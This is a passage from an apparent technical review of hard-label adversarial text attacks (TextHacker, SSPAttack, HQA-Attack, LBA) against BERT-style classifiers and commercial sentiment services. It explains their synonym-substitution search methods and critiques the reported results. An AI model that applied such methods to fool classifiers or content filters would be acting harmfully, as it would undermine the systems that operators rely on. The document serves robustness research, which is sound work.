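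On entailment, TextHacker succeeded more often than the other hard-label attacks but changed slightly more words. Query efficiency can't explain much of the difference on SNLI, because 500 queries are more than enough to try every allowed change to an eight-word hypothesis. The attacker may change only one word, since two changes make exactly 25%, which is too many. With four synonyms per word, this leaves 8 × 4 = 32 possible texts. HLBB's lower success rate more likely comes from its random start, which tries only two or three of the eight positions. TextHacker and PSO both succeeded on about 70% of the hypotheses, which may be close to the most that four synonyms per word allow.

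The comparison with attacks that use scores depends heavily on those attacks' settings. The genetic attack from 2018 succeeded on only 50.9% of IMDB reviews in the main test, with 5.0% of the words changed. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues also ran it with a population of four. It then succeeded on 88.2%, more than TextHacker's 81.5%, but changed 9.4% of the words. A larger population made the genetic attack much less successful within 2,000 queries but kept the successful texts closer to the originals. TextHacker was less sensitive to population size. With a population of 30, it succeeded on 80.6% of reviews, although the share of words it changed rose from 3.4% to 4.7%.

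TextHacker changes a smaller share of words than HLBB and TextHoaxer, but its texts are less similar in meaning to the originals. On IMDB, their semantic similarity was 0.823, compared with 0.849 for HLBB and 0.858 for TextHoaxer. Its replacements are less similar to the words they replace, as one would expect from a search that does not account for meaning. However, its texts had the smallest increase in grammatical errors, 0.4% compared with 0.6% for the other two. Yu and colleagues consider the lower similarity acceptable because the attack is faster.

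### Separating the weights from the search

Yu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of TextHacker in attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews and 2,000 queries.

| Version | Success rate | Perturbation rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights without hybrid local search | 22.4% | 11.9% | 0.715 |
| hybrid local search without weights | 79.6% | 6.2% | 0.775 |
| HLBB's mutation in place of local search | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.775 |
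| always a random synonym | 80.2% | 5.3% | 0.778 |
| always the original word | 81.0% | 5.3% | 0.764 |
| complete attack | 81.5% | 3.4% | 0.823 |

The weights barely affect how often the attack succeeds, but they nearly halve the number of changes. In an average IMDB review, the perturbation rates correspond to about 13 changed words without the weights and 7 with them. The weights are not enough on their own, presumably because replacing words greedily according to the table leaves too many random substitutions in place to get below the 25% limit.

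Without the learned weights, local search does almost exactly as well as HLBB's mutation, so its advantage seems to come from those weights.

The tests do not separate the effect of using the weights to choose positions from the effect of using them to choose words. It is unclear whether the versions that always insert a random synonym or the original word still choose positions by weight. If they do, the choice of word accounts for most of the remaining improvement. A simpler memory, such as a list of failed substitutions, might also save some of the queries, but Yu and colleagues did not test one.

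The paper also compares the learned weights with importance scores based on how BERT's confidence changed when each word was replaced with its candidates. Heatmaps of the weights and scores agree on the most important words. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because it covers only a few example texts and the paper gives no overall measure of agreement. One of the adversarial texts is also a poor example of a successful attack: "A gripping films, played with representations that sunt all devaluted and touching." Four of its twelve words differ from the original, so it would exceed the paper's own 25% limit.

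### The test on Amazon's service

Yu and colleagues also attacked Amazon's commercial sentiment-analysis service, using 20 IMDB reviews and up to 2,000 queries for each. This test appears in the published paper, which doesn't date it, but not in the preprint.

| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation rate | Similarity | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 65% | 5.7% | 0.821 | 8.7 |
| TextHoaxer | 65% | 5.2% | 0.822 | 9.3 |
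| TextHacker | 75% | 3.1% | 0.809 | 5.7 |

The success rates correspond to 15 of the 20 reviews for TextHacker and 13 for each of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The perturbation rates and similarities follow the same pattern as on BERT, which makes them a little more convincing. Yu and colleagues kept the sample small because of the cost of the service. At the full budget, 20 reviews require 40,000 queries per attack.

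### When a learned weight stops being true

A label change depends on every substitution in the text, but the attacker updates the weight table only for the words it has just changed. This can make the weights misleading. In the ten-word review from the section on HLBB, with "flick", "shifting" and "laughable" in the text, the attacker could restore either "film" or "moving", but not both.

Suppose a TextHacker attacker restores "film" first. The review stays negative, so the position weight for "film" falls to −0.5. Restoring "moving" then makes the review positive, so its weight rises to 0.5. In the opposite order, "moving" would get −0.5 and "film" 0.5. The two words contribute nearly equally to the misclassification, but the table ranks whichever one the attacker restores first as unimportant and the other as important.

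The problem can spread through the population because all four texts share the same table. One text may contain "flick" and "laughable", while another may contain "shifting" and "laughable". "Flick" is essential in the first text and absent from the second, but a test on either text changes the weights that guide the search on both.

The paper also describes no way to give recent results more influence than old ones. Just after the random start, a text may have so many substitutions that restoring almost any word leaves it misclassified. Most position weights then fall, including those of words that will matter once the text is closer to the decision boundary, though later tests can correct them.

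These errors mostly waste queries. The attacker still checks each change with the victim model, so a wrong weight can't make a correctly classified text pass as adversarial. The weights only change probabilities, so the attacker may still return to a neglected position. The large drop in perturbation rate on IMDB suggests that the weights are right often enough to help, at least with 2,000 queries. With far fewer queries, the attacker has less chance to correct an early mistake.

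Later attacks also learn from label changes, but in different ways. *SGFL-Attack* likewise rewards or punishes words according to the label, but it also uses word vectors to judge the importance of words and positions. Guo and colleagues count label flips in LBA, though they did not compare it with TextHacker. *PivotAttack* (2026) instead starts from the original text and looks for words that keep the label stable as long as they remain unchanged.

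*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) still uses TextHacker as one of seven individual hard-label baselines. Its method runs three attacks in sequence, because different attacks succeed on different texts. If one fails, the next receives the original text, its correct label and the remaining query budget. Anything TextHacker had learned about the text's words would therefore be lost, even though the next attack targets the same victim model and text.

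## SSPAttack and HQA-Attack: restore words first, then find closer synonyms

TextHacker reduces the number of changed words but does not optimize how well each replacement fits. Two attacks from 2023 address both, without HLBB's population or LeapAttack's estimate of the classifier's gradient. Liu, Xu and colleagues presented *SSPAttack* at AAAI, and later that year the same group presented HQA-Attack at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both attacks start from a random adversarial text. They repeatedly restore as many original words as possible and then look for closer synonyms at the positions that are still changed.

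### SSPAttack

The attacker swaps nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs for random synonyms until the class changes, then removes unnecessary replacements with HLBB's restoration procedure. The second half of the cycle has four steps:

1. Draw a random order for the changed positions, favouring those whose substitute is far from the original word.
2. At each position, try k = 5 random synonyms of the original word in the current text. One that keeps the text misclassified becomes the *anchor*.
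3. List the synonyms that are at least as close to the anchor as to the original word. Query them in order of closeness to the original word, and choose the first that keeps the text misclassified.
4. Insert the chosen word into a copy of the original text, and stop as soon as that copy is misclassified.

The probability in step 1 is

P(position i) = exp(dᵢ) / Σ exp(dⱼ), with dᵢ = ‖v(w′ᵢ) − v(wᵢ)‖²

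where v(w) is a word's counter-fitted vector and the sum runs over the changed positions.

Step 3 skips the synonyms nearest to the original word, on the assumption that they would return the text to its correct class. The anchor is always on the list, so the chosen word is never further from the original than the anchor.

The paper's text defines the anchor as the successful sample most similar to the original word, but its pseudocode uses the first successful sample. The difference matters because a distant anchor makes the attacker skip more of the nearby synonyms.

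### HQA-Attack

HQA-Attack restores words in a different way. The attacker calculates how similar the text would be to the original after each possible restoration, which takes no queries. The attacker then tries the restorations in that order until one leaves the text misclassified, keeps it, and recalculates all the similarities. The procedure ends when no single restoration works. As a formula, each round restores the word

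w* = argmax Sim(x, x′(wᵢ)) × C(x′(wᵢ))

where x′(wᵢ) is the current text with wᵢ restored, and C is 1 if that text is misclassified and 0 if it is not.

With m changed words, this takes between m and m(m + 1)/2 queries. A randomly initialised IMDB review has about 43 substitutions, so the upper limit is about 946 queries, nearly the whole of a 1,000-query budget. A preliminary clean-up removes unnecessary replacements, and with 13 changed words left, the limit falls to 91. Liu and colleagues write that they took this clean-up from HLBB and TextHoaxer, which supports the earlier inference that TextHoaxer's shared starting texts had already gone through restoration.

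The attacker next draws an order for the remaining positions, with probabilities

P(position i) = (2 − dᵢ) / Σ (2 − dⱼ), with dᵢ = 1 − cos(v(wᵢ), v(w′ᵢ)).

At each position, the attacker tries r = 5 random synonyms of the original word. Among those that keep the text misclassified, the one that gives the whole text the highest similarity becomes the *transition synonym*, w̄. The attacker then draws k = 5 synonyms of w̄ itself and calculates the text's similarity with each of them in place, again without queries. If s̄ is the similarity with w̄ and sⱼ the similarity with the j-th of these words, the direction to follow is

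u = Σ αⱼ (v(w̄ⱼ) − v(w̄)), with αⱼ = (sⱼ − s̄) / Σ |s_l − s̄|.

u shifts towards words that raise similarity and away from words that lower it. From the original word's synonym set, the attacker chooses the word whose direction from w̄ has the highest cosine with u, provided the text stays misclassified.

This is still a kind of gradient estimate, but of similarity instead of the classifier's answer. Unlike TextHoaxer's estimate of similarity, it uses real synonyms and needs no queries.

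### One position in both attacks

Suppose the review "A tender portrait of two brothers" currently has "sore" in place of "tender". The synonym set has five words, and the attacker samples two of them instead of the usual five. The invented coordinates below place "tender" at (0, 0), and closeness means straight-line distance.

| Synonym | Vector | Distance from "tender" | Distance from "fragile" | Class returned |
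|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3.6 | positive |
| delicate | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.0 | positive |
| soft | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.2 | negative |
| fragile | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 0 | negative |
| sore | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 2.2 | negative |

In SSPAttack, the attacker samples "gentle" and "fragile", which takes two queries, and "fragile" becomes the anchor. "Gentle" is closer to "tender" than to "fragile", so the attacker discards it. The attacker then tries "delicate", which fails, and "soft", which works, for a total of four queries.

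In HQA-Attack, the same sample makes "fragile" the transition synonym after two queries. Suppose that the text's similarity is 0.80 with "fragile", and that the attacker draws two synonyms of "fragile": "delicate", which gives 0.88, and "brittle", at (6, 3), which gives 0.78. The weights are 0.8 and −0.2, so

u = 0.8 × (−2, 0) − 0.2 × (2, 1) = (−2.0, −0.2).

The cosines with u are 0.995 for "delicate", 0.88 for "gentle", 0.53 for "soft" and −0.36 for "sore". The attacker tries the first three in that order, and "soft" is the first to work. The total is five queries, or four if the attacker has stored the earlier answer for "gentle".

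Trying the synonyms from nearest to furthest would find "soft" in three queries. The sampling saves queries over this scan only when many nearby synonyms fail. If the nearest 20 of 50 synonyms all fail, the scan needs 21 queries, while SSPAttack needs 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 if its anchor rules out 15 of those 20. But if the second-nearest synonym works, the scan needs only two queries, and SSPAttack may never try that word. Neither paper includes this scan as a baseline.

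In the worst case, HQA-Attack also tries every synonym in the set. By Liu and colleagues' own analysis, the number of queries in the last step grows with the size of the set. With 50 synonyms and five samples, one position could take 55 queries, slightly more than a mutation takes in HLBB.

### How the two attacks differ

| | SSPAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration order | calculated once | recalculated after every restoration |
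| Failed restoration | ends the cumulative stage | leads to the next word |
| Positions favoured | most distant substitute | closest substitute |
| Final choice of synonym | closest to the original word, among those on the anchor's side | best match to the direction of rising text similarity |
| New text classified correctly | pseudocode has no repair | earlier substitutes go back in |

SSPAttack tends to start with positions whose substitutes are far from the original words, while HQA-Attack favours those whose substitutes are close. For example, if two substitutes are at cosine distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from their original words and all vectors have length one, SSPAttack starts with the more distant substitute 69% of the time and HQA-Attack 44% of the time. The order affects the result because the attacker builds the new text from the original and stops once the class changes, so later positions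 may get their original words back. Both papers justify random ordering by the variety it produces, but neither compares the two rules.

In both attacks, the attacker tests each new synonym with the old substitutes still in place at the other positions, so synonyms that work individually may fail when combined. HQA-Attack's repair addresses this problem.

### Similarity and perturbation rates

Both papers follow TextHoaxer's design, including the shared random start. In the SSPAttack test on BERT, the similarities and perturbation rates were as follows.

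| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.646, 13.3% | 0.671, 11.9% | 0.735, 10.6% |
| AG News | 0.687, 13.3% | 0.639, 15.4% | 0.734, 10.1% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.713, 6.0% | 0.703, 6.9% | 0.773, 4.6% |
| Yelp | 0.783, 7.0% | 0.740, 9.4% | 0.837, 5.3% |
| IMDB | 0.869, 3.4% | 0.849, 4.9% | 0.909, 2.5% |
| SNLI | 0.354, 18.5% | 0.376, 16.7% | 0.540, 15.9% |
| MNLI | 0.501, 14.4% | 0.529, 12.8% | 0.640, 12.2% |
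| MNLI, other genres | 0.518, 13.6% | 0.541, 12.5% | 0.651, 11.5% |

SSPAttack also beat both attacks on WordCNN and WordLSTM. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with LeapAttack or state the query budget for these results. The budget was probably well above 1,000 queries, because HLBB's figures on Yelp almost equal those it reached after about 10,000 queries in the LeapAttack paper and are much better than its results with 1,000. In a separate test on IMDB with WordLSTM, SSPAttack still led at budgets of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries.

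The HQA-Attack test set the budget at 1,000 queries. HLBB is missing from the table below because TextHoaxer beat it on both measures everywhere.

| Dataset | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.673, 11.9% | 0.616, 14.6% | 0.742, 11.1% |
| AG News | 0.632, 15.8% | 0.626, 16.1% | 0.738, 11.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.702, 6.8% | 0.667, 7.4% | 0.764, 5.6% |
| Yelp | 0.738, 9.6% | 0.727, 9.9% | 0.819, 6.8% |
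| IMDB | 0.847, 5.2% | 0.840, 5.0% | 0.892, 3.6% |
| SNLI | 0.387, 16.6% | 0.350, 19.9% | 0.542, 16.0% |
| MNLI | 0.529, 12.7% | 0.491, 15.7% | 0.647, 12.1% |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.544, 12.5% | 0.502, 15.1% | 0.654, 11.5% |

In an average IMDB review, HQA-Attack changed about eight words and the other two attacks about eleven. On SNLI, HQA-Attack changed almost as many words as TextHoaxer, so its large gain in similarity must come from better synonyms. Trying every one-word substitution in an eight-word hypothesis would take at most 8 × 50 = 400 queries, so this exhaustive search would have been a feasible baseline on SNLI.

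LeapAttack did much worse in this test than in its own paper. In that paper, it reached a similarity of 0.680 and changed 10.4% of words on MR within 750 queries, so the 1,000-query limit probably doesn't explain the difference on MR. Compared with LeapAttack's published figures, HQA-Attack still has higher similarity but changes slightly more words, both on MR and on all three entailment test sets.

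HQA-Attack also had the highest similarity against T5 and DeBERTa, two newer language models. But on Yahoo Answers it changed more words than TextHoaxer, 10.4% compared with 7.7% against T5 and 10.1% compared with 9.4% against DeBERTa.

Liu and colleagues did not test HQA-Attack against SSPAttack, but Chen and colleagues did in the OASIS paper. They allowed 1,000 queries and counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the words and kept similarity at 0.9 or above. HQA-Attack had the higher success rate in all 20 combinations of dataset and victim model. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the success rates on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, were 43.8% for HQA-Attack and 36.0% for SSPAttack. On Yelp, they were 73.9% and 58.2%.

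SSPAttack also did worse than TextHoaxer in 11 of the 12 combinations with WordCNN, WordLSTM and DistilBERT, although the differences were often small. In its own paper, however, SSPAttack had a clear lead. The two comparisons use different measures, and a higher average similarity doesn't guarantee that more texts pass a threshold of 0.9. SSPAttack may also depend on the larger budget that its main test apparently allowed. Chen and colleagues found that SSPAttack, HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer succeeded on largely the same texts in a set of 100 MR reviews.

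### Commercial services

Both papers include attacks on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, each with 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words.

| Test | Attack | Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 queries | TextHoaxer | 0.748, 8.1% | 0.777, 6.3% |
| 750 queries | SSPAttack | 0.803, 7.7% | 0.841, 6.1% |
| 350 queries | TextHoaxer | 0.761, 7.2% | 0.783, 6.2% |
| 350 queries | LeapAttack | 0.732, 10.7% | 0.777, 7.2% |
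| 350 queries | HQA-Attack | 0.818, 7.1% | 0.834, 6.2% |

HQA-Attack again beat TextHoaxer mostly on similarity. On Google's service, its perturbation rate was only 0.06 percentage points lower, or about one fewer changed word across 80 reviews of 20 words each. HQA-Attack's texts also had slightly lower perplexity, 244 compared with 253 on Google and 255 compared with 261 on Alibaba.

The two tests can't be used to compare SSPAttack with HQA-Attack. TextHoaxer got better results with 350 queries in one than with 750 in the other, so the reviews, the starting texts or the services must have differed. Neither paper reports how many of the 100 reviews the attacks flipped.

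### Which parts of HQA-Attack help

The SSPAttack paper has no ablations. Liu and colleagues tested HQA-Attack on WordCNN with one stage removed at a time. The version without the synonym search still restored words but then chose a random synonym that kept the text misclassified.

| Dataset | Random start | No restoration | No synonym search | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.182, 39.2% | 0.744, 12.6% | 0.742, 11.7% | 0.751, 11.2% |
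| AG News | 0.305, 43.5% | 0.802, 16.5% | 0.793, 11.3% | 0.827, 8.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.280, 32.1% | 0.731, 16.0% | 0.797, 7.4% | 0.824, 6.1% |
| Yelp | 0.183, 38.6% | 0.716, 19.3% | 0.852, 7.9% | 0.878, 6.3% |
| IMDB | 0.350, 31.0% | 0.729, 17.2% | 0.922, 3.9% | 0.931, 3.3% |

Restoration matters most on long texts, as it did in HLBB and LeapAttack. The transition synonym and the direction together add between 0.009 and 0.034 to similarity. On every dataset, this is less than half of HQA-Attack's lead over the next best attack. On AG News, for example, choosing at random instead gives a similarity of 0.793, compared with 0.739 for TextHoaxer. Most of the lead must therefore come from the rest of the cycle, in which the attacker restores words, tries working synonyms and keeps the best text found.

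The test also can't separate the effect of the transition synonym from that of the direction, because no version stops at the transition synonym. Drawing 5, 10 or 15 words to estimate the direction changed similarity by at most 0.003 against WordLSTM. Either five words are enough for a good estimate, or the direction has little influence on the result.

### The restoration order and its limits

Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed restoration order is inaccurate because each restored word changes the text, and therefore how much similarity is gained by restoring the next one. To test this, they put their procedure into LeapAttack and attacked WordCNN. Similarity rose on all five datasets, from 0.720 to 0.748 on AG News but only from 0.743 to 0.746 on Yahoo Answers. Perturbation rates fell by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The new procedure also tries further words after a failure, which may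 account for part of the gain.

By this argument, recalculating gives the best next step, but that step may still lead to a worse final text. Suppose an attacker has changed "A quiet, clever film with a memorable ending" to "A quiet, cunning flick with a memorable termination". The positive score, which the attacker cannot see, is invented for this example, and the class changes at 0.50.

| Original words restored | Hidden positive score | Similarity | Class returned |
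|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.38 | 0.80 | negative |
| clever | 0.48 | 0.85 | negative |
| film | 0.43 | 0.84 | negative |
| ending | 0.44 | 0.84 | negative |
| clever, film | 0.53 | 0.89 | positive |
| clever, ending | 0.54 | 0.89 | positive |
| film, ending | 0.49 | 0.88 | negative |

Restoring "clever" gives the highest similarity of any single word, so both attacks restore it first. Neither of the other two words can then be restored without undoing the misclassification, so the search ends with two changed words and a similarity of 0.85. Restoring "film" and "ending" instead would have left one changed word and a similarity of 0.88. Restoring "clever" moves the text most of the way to the decision boundary, but the attacker can't see this because the classifier returns only the class.

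Later stages that start from this text can't correct the mistake, because both attacks look for new synonyms only at positions that are still changed. The attacker may find a milder word for "flick" or "termination", but can't put "cunning" back. Both attacks go back to an earlier adversarial text after repeated failures to improve, but this helps only if that text still had a substitute for "clever".

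Guo and colleagues criticise existing hard-label attacks in general for this kind of greedy search, in which the attacker settles each position without reconsidering it later. Their attack, LBA, keeps every initially changed position open to revision. An attacker could also test restoring words in pairs, but 13 changed words form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, so the number of queries grows quickly.

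Greedy restoration would be optimal under two strong assumptions: each restored word adds a fixed amount to similarity, and every restoration moves the hidden score by the same amount towards the correct class. The attacker could then restore the same number of words whichever ones it chose, so it should choose those with the largest gains. But HQA-Attack's recalculation of the order is useful only if the gains change as words are restored, and greedy search then has no guarantee of finding the best text.

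Liu and colleagues also explain the method informally in terms of the decision boundary. The random start puts the text on the wrong side, and restoration and synonym search then bring it closer to the boundary, which they associate with higher similarity. But in the example, the greedy result and the better pair are almost equally close to the boundary, at 0.48 and 0.49, even though one changes twice as many words as the other. Both papers leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

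### Grouping synonyms by meaning

Both attacks draw their first five synonyms at random, so the sample may contain several near-duplicates and miss other senses of the word. For "tender", it might include "gentle", "soft" and "mild" but not "sore" or "painful". Qiu and colleagues instead search through clusters of synonyms with similar meanings. This can save queries if substituting words from the same cluster usually gives the same class, because the attacker can then learn about the whole cluster from one query. They report that the complete attack needs few queries and produces fluent texts close in meaning to the original.

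## LBA: sampling when only tens or hundreds of queries are allowed

Guo and colleagues designed LBA (Low-query Budget hard-label Attack) to let the attacker revisit positions where it has restored the original word, which SSPAttack and HQA-Attack do not allow. The attacker takes random steps through the possible texts and, before each query, estimates whether the step is worth querying.

### The sampling method behind it

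LBA borrows from *Metropolis-Hastings sampling*, a method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. The user supplies a target function π that gives each text a positive value, higher for more desirable texts. From the current text x, the sampler proposes a new text x′ with probability g(x′|x) and accepts it with probability

α = min(1, π(x′)g(x|x′) / π(x)g(x′|x)).

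If the sampler rejects x′, it stays at x. The g terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other, and they cancel when both directions are equally likely. In that case, the sampler accepts a step from a text with value 0.6 to one with value 0.3 half the time and always accepts the reverse step, so in the long run it visits the first text twice as often as the second. Because the sampler sometimes accepts a worse text, it can leave a local optimum where a greedy search would stop.

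Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, had already used this method in an attack called MHA. Its target function multiplies a language model's probability for the text by the victim model's probability for a wrong class, but a hard-label attacker can't see the victim model's probabilities. Against an SNLI classifier, MHA succeeded on 86.6% of the examples with an average of 682 queries, compared with 76.8% and 972 queries for the 2018 genetic attack. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, used Metropolis-Hastings to make the changes in adversarial texts less noticeable.

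Guo and colleagues believe they are the first to treat query-efficient text attacks as a sampling problem. MHA was also meant to minimize queries to the classifier, so the claim can hold only for hard-label attacks.

### One cycle

The attacker finds a first adversarial text by random initialisation, puts some original words back, and lists the positions at which the text differs from the original. All later substitutions take place at these positions. The attacker then repeats five steps until the budget runs out:

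1. Choose a listed position at random and insert a random synonym of the original word.
2. Calculate the acceptance rate α of the resulting candidate.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and a constant β. If it is not below α, drop the candidate and go back to step 1.
4. Query the victim model about the candidate.
5. If the candidate is misclassified, raise the flip count of the position, put back original words for as long as the text stays misclassified, and keep the result if it is the best so far.

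Steps 1 to 3 use no queries, so the attacker can consider hundreds of candidates even when only 50 queries are allowed. Restoration in step 5 does use queries.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker makes the list before or after the first restoration. If after, the attacker can't change the positions restored then again, as in HQA-Attack. Either way, LBA searches only combinations of positions that the random start changed.

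### The target function

The target function multiplies an estimate of how likely the change is to fool the classifier, which Guo and colleagues call *aggressiveness*, by the quality of the text:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

A(x′) = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t))

Here j is the position the attacker has just changed, and f(j) is its flip count, the number of times a change at that position has produced a misclassified text. The sum runs over all positions in the text.

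Guo and colleagues take a high count to mean that the position is important. But if the current text was already misclassified, the count shows only that the text stayed misclassified after the change, and TextHacker treats that as evidence that a position matters little. The count can still save queries, because a position where several synonyms have worked is a good place to try another.

Quality is a weighted sum of four terms:

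Q = 0.25 S + 0.50 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 P

- S is the semantic similarity between the candidate and the original text.
- C is the reduction in perturbation rate since the first adversarial text.
- G is 0 if the candidate has more grammatical errors than the current text, and 1 otherwise.
- P compares perplexities, as (ppl(x′) − ppl(x)) / (ppl(x′₀) − ppl(x)), with a maximum of 2, where x′₀ is the first adversarial text.

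The printed perplexity term appears to have the wrong sign. It is 0 for a candidate as predictable as the original and 1 for one as unpredictable as the first adversarial text, so a positive weight favors less predictable candidates. The code probably does the opposite. Average perplexity fell from 207 to 189 when Guo and colleagues raised the weights of G and P to 0.40 each, although the grammar term may have caused some of the drop.

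They chose the weights by comparing six settings on MR with 100 queries. The best setting gave the same perturbation rate as their main results (12.4%), so they apparently tuned the weights on the test texts. The tuning doesn't explain LBA's lead, since even the worst setting gave 15.5%, while the next best hard-label attack gave 16.2%.

For the transition term, LBA uses the similarities of the two texts:

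g(x′|x\*), g(x\*|x′) = softmax(1 − S(x\*, x), 1 − S(x′, x))

where x\* is the current text. The softmax function turns the two numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. In the acceptance rate, only their ratio matters, and it simplifies to exp(S(x\*, x) − S(x′, x)).

### An acceptance rate worked through

This example continues with the previous section's sentence, "A quiet, clever film with a memorable ending", after greedy restoration has put "clever" back and left the other two initial changes, "flick" and "termination", in place. It assumes that the position of "clever" is still on LBA's list and that the attacker proposes "cunning" there again. The paper gives no formula for C, so the table uses the share of the initial changes that the attacker has undone. The perplexity values are invented and follow the printed formula.

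| | Current text (clever, flick, termination) | Candidate (cunning, flick, termination) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, S | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Changes undone, C | 0.33 | 0 |
| Grammar, G | 1 | 1 |
| Perplexity, P | 0.70 | 1 |
| Quality, Q | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The quality ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The transition terms are 0.5125 for the step back and 0.4875 for the step forward, a ratio of 1.05. The product of these two ratios is 0.79. The attacker then multiplies this by the ratio of the aggressiveness terms, which depends only on the difference between the flip counts of the position now proposed and the position changed before it.

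| Difference in flip counts | Aggressiveness ratio | α |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.72 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The counts soon outweigh everything else, so a position three flips behind has almost no chance of being queried, however good the candidate. This works against the aim of keeping positions open. The paper calls f a "frequency" but defines it as a number of times. If f were a proportion between 0 and 1, the effect would be much milder, since the ratio could not exceed 2.72.

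If the attacker does accept "cunning", the query returns "negative" and restoration begins. Restoring "film" or "ending" first can lead to the better text, in which "cunning" is the only change, but restoring "clever" first leads back to the current text. The paper doesn't specify an order, but the usual one, by similarity, would start with "clever".

As printed, the transition term also slightly favours the worse synonym, although Guo and colleagues write that it helps the search find semantically coherent texts. Suppose a closer synonym raises similarity from 0.85 to 0.90 and nothing else changes. Quality rises by about 2%, but the transition ratio falls by about 5%, so α is 0.97. For the opposite step, to the less similar text, α is 1.

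### Whether LBA is Metropolis-Hastings sampling

A sampler is *ergodic* if its samples eventually follow the target distribution wherever it starts. Guo and colleagues write that Metropolis-Hastings sampling converges if it is ergodic, and that their changing target function naturally satisfies this condition as the counts accumulate.

Changing a sampler while it runs can destroy this property. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (Chotard, 2026) gives the example of a sampler that takes small steps outside a certain region and large steps inside it. Each step size would be valid alone, but switching between them makes the sampler spend too much time outside the region. Two conditions together rule out such problems. *Diminishing adaptation* means that the changes to the sampler's behaviour shrink towards zero. *Containment* means that the time the sampler would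 need to approach its target, if adaptation stopped, does not grow without limit.

LBA also changes the target distribution. For this case, *Convergence of adaptive and interacting Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Fort, Moulines and Priouret, 2011) requires that the successive targets converge to the intended distribution and that the adaptation diminish to zero quickly enough for the sampler to track the changing target.

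Accumulating counts does not ensure any of this. Each new flip multiplies a position's weight by 2.72 relative to the others, however many flips the attacker has recorded. If one position's weight grows far larger than the rest, further flips eventually make little difference, but only because the sampler has almost stopped accepting changes elsewhere. The sampler then takes longer and longer to reach other texts, which containment is supposed to prevent.

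Even if the counts stayed fixed, A(x′) would still depend on the position the attacker changed last, so the same text could have different values depending on how the attacker reached it. The target function therefore doesn't assign a single probability to each text, and it is unclear what distribution the sampler should converge to.

The transition term also differs from the probability of the proposal. The attacker chooses the position and the synonym at random, so swapping one synonym for another is normally as likely as swapping them back, and the correct ratio is 1. *R&R* (2021), which describes another text attack, states a similar departure more explicitly. It compares its method with Metropolis-Hastings, omits part of the acceptance rule, and reports that this favours higher-scoring sentences and helps the attack.

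LBA also departs from standard Metropolis-Hastings by comparing α with a random number between 0 and β, instead of between 0 and 1. The paper gives no value for β. With β = 2, the attacker would accept every candidate half as often as usual, which would not change the long-run distribution. It would also use no extra queries, because rejecting a candidate doesn't require one. With β = 0.5, the attacker would always accept a candidate with an α of 0.5 or more, and so would not distinguish between texts whose values differ by less than a factor of two.

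The prose and the pseudocode also seem to differ on when the current text changes. In the prose, an accepted candidate becomes the current text whatever class the victim model returns. The attacker can then pass through correctly classified texts to reach a separate group of adversarial ones, but the target function does not mark the texts in between as failures. In the pseudocode, the update appears to come after the check for misclassification, so the current text is always adversarial. This would be valid in Metropolis-Hastings because it amounts to giving correctly classified texts a target value of zero. But the attacker could then reach only adversarial texts connected to the first one by a chain of changes that never restores the correct class.

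For these reasons, LBA as published has no convergence guarantee. This matters little in practice, because such a guarantee would concern only the limit of infinitely many steps, and the attacker returns the best text found rather than a typical sample. LBA is better described as a randomised local search in which the attacker uses the acceptance rule to choose which candidates to query.

### Results at the smallest budgets

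Guo and colleagues compared LBA with HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack. TextHoaxer came second in perturbation rate on all four datasets at the smallest budget. The table shows the results against BERT, with initialisation queries counted.

| Dataset | Queries | Success rate, all five attacks | Perturbation rate (TextHoaxer / LBA) | Similarity (TextHoaxer / LBA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 21.6% / 14.0% | 0.794 / 0.848 |
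| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 25.4% / 14.3% | 0.788 / 0.850 |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 17.2% / 8.2% | 0.858 / 0.926 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 14.1% / 4.2% | 0.903 / 0.973 |

LBA changed an average of about three words per MR review and nine per IMDB review, while TextHoaxer changed about four and 30. In one example from the test with 100 queries, LBA changed BERT's answer for an MR review to negative by replacing only "best" with "preferable" in a phrase about the best espionage picture in weeks. TextHoaxer changed seven words in the same review.

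All five attacks again have the same success rate because they share a random initialisation, so LBA improves only the quality of the adversarial texts. TextFooler succeeded on only 14% to 40% of the texts at these budgets, even though it had access to the classifier's scores. Ranking the words by importance alone takes it about half of the 400 queries on an average IMDB review.

Guo and colleagues report that LBA's average perturbation rate at the smallest budgets is 56.18% lower than that of the second-best attack. But the figures in the table give a reduction of about 48%, from an average of 19.6% to 10.2%.

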